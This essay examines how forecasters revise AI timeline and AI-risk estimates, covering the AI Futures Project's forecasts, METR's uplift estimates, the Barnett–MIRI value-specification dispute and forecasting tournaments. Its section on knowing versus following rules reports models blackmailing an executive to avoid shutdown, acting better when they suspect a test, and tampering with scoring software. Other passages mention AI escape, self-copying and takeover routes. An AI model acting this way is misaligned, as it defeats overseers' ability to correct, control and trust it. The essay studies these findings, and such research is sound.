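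None of the three methods can rule out a mistake in the shared projection of computing power, or the possibility that Kokotajlo's expectations produced the agreement. Building a separate model could test the projection, and outside forecasters could test for Kokotajlo's influence by choosing their own inputs before seeing any dates. A METR researcher's forecast of when AI will automate nearly all AI research would be of little use as a separate model, because it uses what METR describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

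An estimate of uplift by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, shows how a result can stay nearly the same across many variations and still depend on a premise they all share. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not speed up the rest of their work. A standard economic formula then implies that their overall productivity rose by a factor of √8, or 2.8. When he varied how easily extra code can substitute for other research work, the estimate stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range.

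All these versions treat a line of code written with AI as equal to a line written before. In a more detailed model, where AI speeds up writing unimportant code more than important code, Kwa got 2.3 to 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, the range falls to 1.8 to 2.1. The narrow range of his first answers showed only that they hardly depended on one uncertain assumption.

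*Beware Surprising and Suspicious Convergence* (Gregory Lewis, 2016) discusses agreement that looks too convenient. In its example, a man argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his friend says she cares more about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. The best choice by one standard is rarely also the best by a very different one, so she should suspect him of defending a conclusion he already held.

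Kokotajlo's convergence is less suspicious, since three sound methods should give similar dates for the same event. But they should not agree very closely if each is imprecise, and reasonable changes to the uplift method's inputs can move its date between 2027 and 2030. The close agreement could be due to luck or to something the methods share, so it supports at most a small increase in confidence, which is what Kokotajlo made.

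### How the forecasts moved

The team's median dates for the Automated Coder moved earlier twice between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Halstead's first published median, in August, was January 2029. The ranges are much wider than the differences between these dates. Lifland gave a 10% chance to dates before June 2027 and 10% to dates after October 2070. The August forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The earlier ones were unclear about this, so part of the last change may come from the new definition.

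Newspapers had reported the December forecasts as a much longer delay than the forecasters meant to convey. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that several articles compared the team's earlier most likely year, 2027, with a median from the new model. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median is usually later than its most likely year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. One reader thought the date had slipped by four years, from 2027 to 2031, and said he trusted the team less because of it.

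The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. New AI systems had continued METR's fast recent trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the required horizon from three years to one. Going from a 70-minute horizon to three years takes 12.3 doublings, so at a steady pace the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months. Lowering the required horizon brings it forward by another six.

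The team also checks the *AI 2027* scenario against events. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a well-known coding benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. Software uplift was also behind the scenario, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

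One of the grades depended on the wrongly drawn curve from the *AI 2027* website. Time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace predicted by that curve, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the actual model, in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027.

By August 2026 the team put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. It gets a date by dividing the scenario's 21 months from April 2025 to automated coding by the pace. At 75%, the 21 months become 28 and the date is mid-2027. At 60%, it is early 2028. Kokotajlo saw this as further convergence with his other three methods, but he was partly counting the same evidence again, because time horizons, uplift and revenue are all among the measurements that determine the pace.

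### METR's November report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved the forecasts again in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about 1.9 times as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

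The three methods agreed, but that didn't protect against this error because they all used the same model of how AI speeds up research. In August, Lifland and Halstead had also moved their personal forecasts later to allow for unknown problems, but this error had made progress in the model too slow.

The November update gives a unanimous forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, and is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update again used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about its own work.

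According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The 80% share is a guess, and if it were actually 40%, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.7. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

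Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR did not rule out growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

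Tadepalli also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. The median OpenAI researcher would give up only 40% of their team's headcount to keep the newest AI, which he converts into a speed-up of about 1.3. But OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the total speed-up must be larger if GPT-5.2 was useful.

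Someone who accepts that Anthropic's progress has accelerated can therefore still doubt the 2027 forecast. Suppose she thinks METR has a 60% chance of being right about AI's share of the acceleration. If she gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 if METR is right, and a 20% chance otherwise, her overall probability is 50%. Evidence that more computing power for experiments explained most of the acceleration would lower that probability towards 20%, no matter how many of the November methods had agreed.

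## The claim that AI would fail to grasp human values

Most of the arguments discussed so far used numbers, so a critic could change one and recalculate the result. Early writers on AI risk argued mainly in prose, and people still disagree about which premises those writers relied on. That makes it hard to say how much an error in one premise should matter.

Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) started a long dispute of this kind. Barnett said that researchers at MIRI had expected it to be hard to state human values in a form a machine could use. But OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ordinary moral questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett concluded that Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should probably become more optimistic about alignment, the problem of building AI that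 pursues the goals its developers intend. All three replied that he had misunderstood their argument.

### A function that judges outcomes

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates the original worry with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever its user asks for more likely. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the device to move her away from the building. An explosion that hurls her body into the street would satisfy the request. The user could add that she must be alive, and then that she must not be badly burned, but each new version would still leave out something he cares about.

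Barnett's claim was about value specification, which he defined as writing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He said repeatedly that he was not accusing MIRI of expecting a superintelligent AI to misunderstand people. An AI could understand human values without giving anybody such a function, because it might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 stated its judgements openly when asked, so developers could ask its successors to score the results of another AI's actions and use the scores to train that AI.

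He did not think this solved alignment, because someone would still have to make an AI adopt the values the function described. In the comments on his post, he gave the general plan a better than even chance of working, assuming researchers also found a way to make an AI keep the objective they had trained it on. Kokotajlo objected that this last step sounded like basically the whole alignment problem.

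### Understanding values and caring about them

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because all that detail has to get into the AI's preferences, where a mistake is easy to make and dangerous. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, because the bearings might be necessary but were never the main obstacle.

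Soares estimated that choosing a good goal was less than 20% of the problem, and that most of the rest was the difficulty of getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal. He also thought Barnett was testing the wrong ability. Knowing that a woman in labour needs to get to hospital is easy, but a goal for a superintelligence has to remain good when something far more capable than people pursues it as hard as it can.

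Bensinger expected AI to learn to understand human values more easily than to care about them. He argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, and that poor reasoning in one subject usually causes mistakes in others. But an AI that cares nothing for people may still be excellent at astrophysics. The commenter 1a3orn answered that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise bad preferences as directly as false beliefs. Bensinger replied that training acts only on behaviour. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might work out that it will get further by doing what its developers want. It would then act during training just like an AI with the intended goal, so training would not select against it.

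### What the older texts support

Several texts from before GPT-4 support Barnett's view that MIRI saw two problems. MIRI's first research agenda, from 2014, called a solution to value learning "vital" because "beneficial behavior" is difficult to specify (*MIRI Technical Research Agenda*). Taylor and colleagues (2016) separated research on specifying goals from research on making AI safe even when the goals are slightly wrong. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

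Bensinger, who helped prepare MIRI's material on the cauldron, says the example was a toy problem, meant to show that nobody could formally describe even a simple task in a way that would be safe for a powerful optimiser to carry out. He says it was never a prediction that real AI would be unable to fill a cauldron. He concedes that MIRI should have been more explicit about the difficulty of getting an AI to adopt the intended goal.

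The distinction between understanding and caring is also old. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines an AI that has the goal of making people happy and that implants electrodes in their brains to achieve it. The AI may understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. MIRI's 2017 agenda compares such an AI to people who know that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. These passages show that MIRI didn't invent the distinction after GPT-4 appeared. But the AI in Bostrom's example does care about the goal it was given, and the harm comes from how badly that goal was stated. Barnett makes the same point about Bensinger's older essay on a genie that "knows but doesn't care".

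Soares defended his consistency by quoting the abstract of his paper *The Value Learning Problem*, where he warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them. That warning is missing from the abstract MIRI included when it announced the paper in *New report* (2015), so it presumably comes from a later version. In the original abstract, Soares warned instead that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". Each side can therefore find support in a version of the same paper.

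Some popular writing did suggest that AI would lack understanding. *Value is complex and fragile*, an older introduction to the subject, claims that a mind that did not evolve with humans "wouldn't know what not to do". Long before the dispute, the researcher Kaj Sotala wrote in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) that MIRI, himself included, had made a very strong claim about the difficulty of giving AI human values, and that he was no longer sure it was justified. He retreated to the claim that human values are harder to "learn and internalize" than most other concepts, a phrase that combines understanding values with caring about them.

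MIRI was wrong about the order in which AI would gain abilities. Bensinger accepts that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science. If they expected language ability to arrive only just before superintelligence, they had little reason to plan on using it for alignment. Barnett suggests that this expectation is partly why stating human values looked so hard.

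The texts show that MIRI thought specifying human values was a serious problem and also expected difficulty in making AI care about them. They don't show how much each problem contributed to MIRI's pessimism, because none of the passages quoted in the dispute gives a probability for either.

### The same evidence under four readings

A small calculation shows why that matters. Let s be the probability that people fail to state human values well enough, and a the probability that an AI fails to adopt them even if they succeed. Alignment requires success at both, so the probability of misaligned AI is

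1 − (1 − s) × (1 − a)

The four readers in the table all start at 80%, for different reasons. Those who thought stating values was hard are then assumed to lower s to 10% because of GPT-4. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the reader thought was hard | s before | a | Misalignment before | Misalignment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only stating values | 80% | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Both, about equally | 50% | 60% | 80% | 64% |
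| Mostly getting AI to adopt them | 28% | 72% | 80% | 75% |
| Only getting AI to adopt them | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Barnett's reading of MIRI is close to the second row. The third row assigns a fifth of the total difficulty to stating values, the most that is consistent with Soares's remark. That fifth is measured on a logarithmic scale because the chances of success multiply. Yudkowsky's account fits the last row. All four readers can agree about what GPT-4 did and still disagree about how much it should change their confidence, with answers ranging from zero to 70 points.

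Zvi thought that confidence in the argument had to change by some amount. If GPT-4 had lacked common sense about morality, people would have taken that as bad news, so its success must be at least slightly good news. Suppose a reader who was 80% confident in the argument had thought success and failure equally likely, and would have risen to 85% after a failure. To be consistent, she must drop to 75% after a success. She can stay at 80% only if she would also have stayed there had GPT-4 given appalling moral advice.

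The calculation assumes that a stays the same, but large language models may have changed it too. One commenter on MIRI's side called language models a small reason for optimism and deep learning in general a "huge" reason for pessimism, because it produces systems whose workings nobody understands. In the second row, raising a from 60% to 78% would cancel the improvement. But if a reliable judge of outcomes makes training easier and lowers a to 50%, the probability of misalignment falls to 55%.

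GPT-4's grasp of human values also didn't show that they are simple. Martin Randall, another commenter, pointed out that Yudkowsky traces them to evolution, which implies that they are less complex than the human genome. GPT-4 is about a thousand times larger than the genome, so on that theory its ability to represent human values is unsurprising. The change was that nobody had to write those values down by hand.

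Barnett thought that MIRI's current arguments mattered far more than whether its old ones were mistaken. A commenter disagreed, because a record of errors in one direction is evidence about how far to trust the same people now. The commenter is right about readers who rely on MIRI's judgement, and Barnett is right about readers who have examined the arguments themselves, for whom it matters which row of the table described their own reasons.

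### Knowing a rule and following it

The size of *a* is partly an empirical question. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepted that GPT-4 might have understood human morality without caring about it, but found it more plausible that its good behaviour was genuine. Since then, researchers have found clear cases in which models describe the right behaviour and then do something else.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, a model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead. Direct instructions not to do such things made blackmail much less common but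 did not eliminate it.

Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and it knew of no similar case in real use. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was being tested. A model may therefore behave better when it suspects a test, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

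Cheating on programming tasks is a less contrived example. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the software scoring its work. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time. Newer models still have the problem, as METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed.

These results are strong evidence that describing human values well is not enough to make a model act on them. They support the distinction Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger insisted on, and give a reader some reason to raise *a*. They are weaker evidence for MIRI's degree of pessimism, because models still do roughly what people intend in most ordinary use. The cheating also fits 1a3orn's view of training. If developers reward a model for passing tests, it may learn to pass them by any means. On this view, better scoring might correct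 the problem, whereas Bensinger's example of the AI that wants digits of pi suggests that better scoring might only teach a model to hide its aims.

One commenter who sided with MIRI thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but doubted that they still would if they were much more capable and under much stronger pressure to achieve results. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round their safety training) without separate filters on inputs and outputs. This is useful because he has specified evidence that would count against his view.

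### A long list of things that must go right

Even if one reason for pessimism fails, others may be enough to justify it. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%. He listed about 15 things that have to go right for humanity to survive. For example, a leading organisation needs enough time to align its system, researchers have to notice every lethal problem in advance, and managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones. The argument for catastrophe is disjunctive because failure at any of them could be fatal.

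Suppose survival depends on meeting 15 requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met once the others are. The chance of catastrophe is then 96.5%. If a critic proves that one of the requirements will certainly be met, that chance falls only to 95.6%. Randall made a similar point about Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. He joked that Barnett had dealt with half of one, which left enough to kill everyone 42.5 times.

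Soares anticipated the objection that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, by multiplying the chances of many good outcomes that tend to occur together. He agreed that the outcomes are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the simple product. He thought this helped little because he saw few signs of competence, and cited the American government's response to COVID-19.

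The correlation can still matter a lot. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent, and that it has a 97% chance of meeting each requirement if it is and about a 76% chance if it isn't. The average is still 80%, but the probability of survival is now 14%, four times as high as before. Almost all of that 14% comes from the case in which humanity is competent, so evidence about competence would change the forecast far more than success at any single requirement.

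Titotal, who later criticised the AI 2027 model, pointed out that the list omits one of Soares's assumptions, that a misaligned AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. If the chance of defeat were only 30%, the 96.5% would fall to 29%, however many ways alignment could fail. Bensinger defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is easy to exceed. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about three days of playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice, so the example is better evidence of how far AI might outperform people than of how easily it would win a conflict in the physical world.

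Sotala also argued, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), that AI could cause a catastrophe by any of several routes. An AI might gain dangerous power by improving itself quickly, by acting together with other systems, or because people gradually hand over control. It might become independent by escaping or because its owners release it. He added that it could cause a catastrophe without dominating the world. Because there are several routes, his conclusion doesn't depend heavily on how fast AI will improve. An error about AI's goals would weaken it much more, because most of these routes require a system that would use its power harmfully.

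Routes can also be linked through the measures people take against them. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several ways the next few years could go badly, and warns that a remedy for one may worsen another. For instance, restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies could reduce misuse but also concentrate power. Ruling out one route may therefore lower the total risk by more or less than a simple calculation implies, depending on which measures people drop in response.

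### Restating the list as a chain

Someone who wants a lower estimate of the risk can reverse Soares's list and ask what has to go wrong. Bensinger set out the case as numbered premises in 2023, after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard statement of it. He argued that AGI with broad scientific ability will not value human survival by default, that systems that don't value it will want to kill everyone if they can, that early systems will become capable enough to do so, and that no breakthrough in alignment or international coordination will come first. If each of these four claims has an 80% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is 41%.

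The probabilities of survival and catastrophe must add up to 100%, which gives a check on both forms. Carlsmith's six premises give catastrophe a probability of 5.1%, and the illustrative version of Soares's list gives survival 3.5%. A reader who found both persuasive, and applied them to the same period, would have accounted for less than 9% of the total probability. She must have set some probabilities too low, or left out many ways that survival or catastrophe could happen.

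The chain makes it easier to see which steps every route shares. Difficulties with alignment all belong to Carlsmith's third premise, to which he gave 40%. If the evidence from GPT-4 reduces that difficulty by a fifth, as in the second row of the earlier table (from 80% to 64%), the third premise falls to 32% and the total falls from 5.1% to 4.1%. On the list, the same evidence removes one obstacle among many and seems to change almost nothing.

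### Replacing a failed premise

Other parts of the early case for concern have changed too. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) traces how later writers departed from *Superintelligence*. In that book, Bostrom assumed that AI would probably become superintelligent in a sudden jump, which supported his claims that one system could overpower everyone else and that engineers could not solve alignment by trial and error. Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the sudden jump but argued that misaligned AI could still take control of the future gradually. Other writers turned to misuse of AI and to war between great powers, neither of which requires misaligned AI.

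Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, examined the classic arguments for AI risk in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He doubted that AI capabilities would jump suddenly, and that engineers would build a very capable AI before giving it a goal. In practice, engineers usually improve an AI's abilities and behaviour together, since a cleaning robot that smashes vases would not be useful. His criticism left the old premises unsupported but did not show that they were false, and he still wanted much more work on AI safety.

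When a premise fails, people who are determined to keep the conclusion can usually find a new reason for it. The new argument may still be right, even if it appears only afterwards, but it helps to check whether anyone had made it before then. The worry that AI would understand its developers and disregard them passes this check easily, since Bostrom described it in 2014. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) also argued before GPT-4's release that systems trained like the best models of the time could learn to deceive people for higher reward.

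The replacement also needs support that does not depend on the failed premise. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay points out that the danger of an arms race, one of the newer concerns, depends on countries expecting sudden progress to give the leader a decisive advantage. That expectation could cause a race even if it is false. Arguments that seem separate may also turn out to be one. Richard Ngo listed at least six distinct arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). He later decided that three of them and part of another were facets of a single argument, and stopped regarding one of the rest as a safety problem. The gap between knowing and caring has more independent support, because the blackmail and cheating results would be evidence for it whatever anyone had once believed about stating human values.

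Losing a reason that carried weight should lower confidence, unless new evidence makes up for it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that he had estimated a 5% to 10% chance that training a model purely to predict text would produce an agent with goals of its own. After much larger models still showed no sign of this, he lowered his estimate to between 1% and 5%, but he remained concerned about other routes to misalignment. If those other routes had a combined probability of 30% and were independent of this one, moving from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second would lower his total from about 35% to 32%.

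Readers can easily mistake a fall of three points for a refusal to change one's mind, and they can tell the difference only if there is a published estimate for each route. MIRI's researchers had published no such estimate for the difficulty of stating human values. If that difficulty never contributed to their pessimism, they were right not to change their overall view when GPT-4 appeared. But in that case the stories about genies and enchanted brooms were never good reasons for anyone else to share that pessimism, and readers who were persuaded by them should have become less worried.

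## Forecasters who misjudged near-term AI progress

Few readers can check every argument about AI risk, so many rely on people with good records as forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large group of such forecasters about AI. On average they gave low probabilities to several things that AI achieved within three years, and also to human extinction from AI. How much one mistake should change confidence in a forecaster's other estimates depends on whether the same cause affected them, as with undiscovered errors in a model.

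### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, whose track records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Over four stages they made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them in teams, with prizes for good explanations. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for distant dates the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

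Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median probabilities for the period to 2100.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. The experts were not typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

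Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, but these groups had only 16 and 5 members, respectively. Superforecasters also did better mainly because they predicted one another's forecasts well, which may only show that they form a small community and have talked a lot.

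### Three years later

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters assigned to four results in AI. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
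| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But general improvements in language models contributed to all four, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than the olympiad result alone, which favours the experts by less than four to one.

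Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than actually was, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. Experts in both fields had expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

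Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than a rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster could score well overall by expecting little change, although this worked badly for AI.

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. Short-run accuracy is therefore little help in choosing between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%. The result is only weak evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, because the questions also covered weapons and energy, and an overall score could hide a link specific to AI.

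Suppose a reader starts by trusting both groups equally, which gives a 1.7% chance of extinction from AI. If accuracy about AI progress were fully informative about who is right on AI risk, odds of four to one in favor of the experts would raise her estimate to 2.5%. If she thought there was only a 30% chance that such accuracy was informative at all, her estimate would be 1.9%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence confirming their views, and did so more freely when the results would not soon embarrass them. The same pattern could arise if the danger comes from abilities that AI did not yet have. Under either explanation, near-term results are weak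 evidence of who is right when both sides made similar near-term predictions.

One tournament question due in 2030 could be more informative. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. If he does, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

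### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of 11. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. For the other group, the researchers started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff and recruited people they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The study defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

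Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. Most of the answers were due by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but they hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

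A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* said that the case for high risk had failed to move intelligent sceptics with good records, and took this as a very strong sign that the case is weak. The commenter would have felt differently if the sceptics had raised their estimates even to 1% or 2%. This argument relies on the superforecasters having good judgement about AI, so their later misses on AI weaken it. Another commenter suggested that predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than predicting continuity, so an argument's length alone should not count against it.

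### Why today's belief is an average

An answer that someone thought unlikely must change her estimate more than one she thought likely. If she gives yes a 20% chance and no an 80% chance, yes must move her estimate four times as far as no, in the opposite direction. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, a consequence of the formula of total probability. Under this rule, her current estimate equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold after each answer, weighted by the probability of that answer. If she expects the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she already has a reason to raise it now.

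A concerned participant whom the study calls Riley put the risk of catastrophe at 30%. One proposed crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimates had halved. Riley gave this a 20% chance and would then lower the estimate to 15%. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants what they would believe after a no, but calculated it from the rule:

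(30% − 0.2 × 15%) / 0.8 = 33.75%

Riley's estimate would therefore fall by 15 points if the unlikely good news came, and rise by less than four if it didn't.

The rule also limits how much a sceptic can expect her estimate to change. If it is 0.1%, she cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%, or more than a 0.5% chance that it will reach 20%. Someone whose estimate is 20% can consistently believe there is up to an 80% chance that it will fall to 0.1%. Most evidence should leave a consistent sceptic close to where she began, so the sceptics' small movement in 2023 does not prove that they were stubborn.

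### The answers that would change minds

The table gives each group's median answers for some of the questions that mattered most. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not average to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
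| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
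| The same finding | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Such a change would probably reflect new evidence, but the result also means both groups planned to rely partly on their peers.

Advances in AI's abilities affected the risk estimates much less. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and put the risk at 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it did not. AI has since solved famous open problems, which by the sceptics' own answers gives them almost no reason to worry more. The concerned group's median risk estimate was slightly lower if AI solved such problems than if it did not.

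The question about copying and evading shutdown did the most to narrow the gap between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Blake, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who puts it at 22.9%. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if testers found these abilities and fall to 19.4% if they did not, while Blake's would hardly change either way. Using a probability of yes between Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the two.

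The expected gap narrows only because Yael and Blake disagree about how likely the finding is. It stays at 22.7 points under Yael's probability, because Yael cannot expect to become less worried on average. It shrinks to 20.9 points under Blake's, because Blake thinks Yael will probably see no such finding and become less worried.

### What a low estimate depended on

Suppose a superforecaster gave extinction a 0.38% chance and the olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, as her group did. If the lack of a medal would have lowered her extinction estimate even slightly, to 0.37%, then by the same rule the medal should have raised it to 0.80%.

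A forecaster who underestimated AI progress may need to raise her estimate of extinction risk, depending on why it was low. Two sceptics could both put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% for different reasons. One thinks there is a 4% chance that dangerously capable AI arrives this century, and a 10% chance that it causes extinction if it does. The other thinks there is an 80% chance that it arrives but only a 0.5% chance that it then causes extinction, because society would notice problems and adapt. If rapid progress convinces both that arrival is 90% likely, the first sceptic's estimate of extinction risk rises to 9%, but the second's rises only to 0.45%.

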